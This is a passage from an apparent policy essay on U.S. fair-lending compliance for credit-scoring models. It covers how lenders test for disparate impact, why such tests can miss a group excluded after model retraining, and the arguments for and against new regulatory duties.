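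### How fair-lending teams worked

Black and colleagues provide the best account of those tests, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. They did the interviews before the CFPB finished its new rule. Every interviewee at a lender subject to fair-lending law described a team dedicated to complying with that law.

A lender typically begins by rating a new model's risk, and gives the closest scrutiny to models that directly affect consumers. Staff then remove protected characteristics from the model's features, check whether each remaining feature is sensibly related to creditworthiness, and look for features that closely track race or another protected characteristic. Lenders also test for disparate impact and search for less discriminatory models, but their methods vary widely.

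Removing a feature that identifies a group can protect the group's members from the effect of a few unlucky defaults, but it can also keep the model from using their good repayment record.

The interviewees' accounts suggest that inspections kept this work going. Financial regulators can send examiners into a bank without waiting for a complaint, while the agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. Inspections matter here because a person rejected by a retrained model cannot know that the lender stopped collecting evidence about people like her, so she has little reason to complain.

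Black and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and referrals, so lenders with active programmes may be over-represented. The federal government has also begun to dismantle the system they describe. One lawyer said the CFPB had made it clear that lenders must ensure their models cause no disparate impact, but the CFPB now takes the opposite view of ECOA. The teams may continue because mortgage and state laws still apply, but they may do less now that examiners put less pressure on them.

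U.S. fair-lending law also doesn't cover companies that only sell credit scores. It places the duty on the lender, whereas the EU places most of it on the developer.

### A group that the tests don't look for

Fair-lending tests compare protected groups, so whether they detect an exclusion depends on who is in the excluded group. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, including a group of 200. It used to approve 70 percent of that group, but after retraining it approves none of them. A common test divides a protected group's approval rate by everyone else's. A rule of thumb borrowed from employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning.

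| The 200 excluded applicants | Comparison | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 women and 90 men | 5,000 women with 5,000 men | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 160 Black applicants and 40 others | 1,000 Black applicants with 9,000 others | 0.83 | 0.65 |

(The first row assumes that the lender originally approved 60 percent of women and 62 percent of men. The second assumes 50 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of others.)

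In both rows, 140 people lose loans they would otherwise have received. The test clearly detects the exclusion in the second row but misses the one in the first. The first exclusion would probably not break discrimination law, because renters in new jobs, people who earn in cash and applicants with a single old account are not protected groups.

Reviewing a single model can also miss the problem. The procedures that Black and colleagues describe begin with a particular model, and the FinRegLab framework has banks validate one chosen model before launch. A reviewer who looks only at the latest model sees that it gives renters in new jobs low ratings, which may be reasonable. To recognize the problem, the reviewer would also need to know that the lender used to approve these people, that they repaid, and that it stopped collecting their outcomes during a year of stricter approvals.

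### The case against new duties

The simplest objection to new duties is their cost. The CFPB expects its 2026 rule to reduce lenders' compliance costs and legal exposure, and thinks some of the savings could reach consumers as lower prices, faster applications or more products. It had no data to quantify these benefits and acknowledged that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's requirements for high-risk systems are already excessive and that the 2026 delay only provided more time.

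Supporters of stricter rules reply that exclusion also costs lenders money. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions could gain $2 billion a year in revenue by giving Black customers the same access to financial products as white customers. But lenders would have to subtract the cost of any added defaults from that revenue.

A duty to lend below the cutoff would conflict with supervisors' other aim of keeping banks safe, because many more of these loans would fail, as Monedo's did. A large bank could absorb the losses on a small number of them. A small bank that approved 1 percent of the applicants it would otherwise reject might make one or two such loans a year, too few to learn anything from.

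If a regulator penalised lenders for rejecting too many people from a group, they might also respond by advertising less to that group or dropping the product. In 2010, when the government threatened to expel mortgage lenders with high default rates, some large lenders raised their minimum scores. That threat concerned defaults, but the response suggests that lenders may avoid borrowers who create legal risk.

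These objections are much weaker against duties that don't require lenders to make extra loans. A regulator could require lenders to keep their old models and loan records, count loans by segment in every retraining round, and run the old and new models on the same applications. This would take staff time, and some of the differences found between the models would be harmless. But nobody knows how often retraining shuts out creditworthy groups, so a duty to gather evidence about it is easier to justify than a duty to lend.

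Lenders might still resist comparing their models, because a written finding that a model wrongly excludes people could become evidence in a lawsuit. Regulation B protects some of the tests that lenders run on themselves, but not an analysis of their existing loan files. A regulator that wanted lenders to make the comparison honestly might have to extend that protection.
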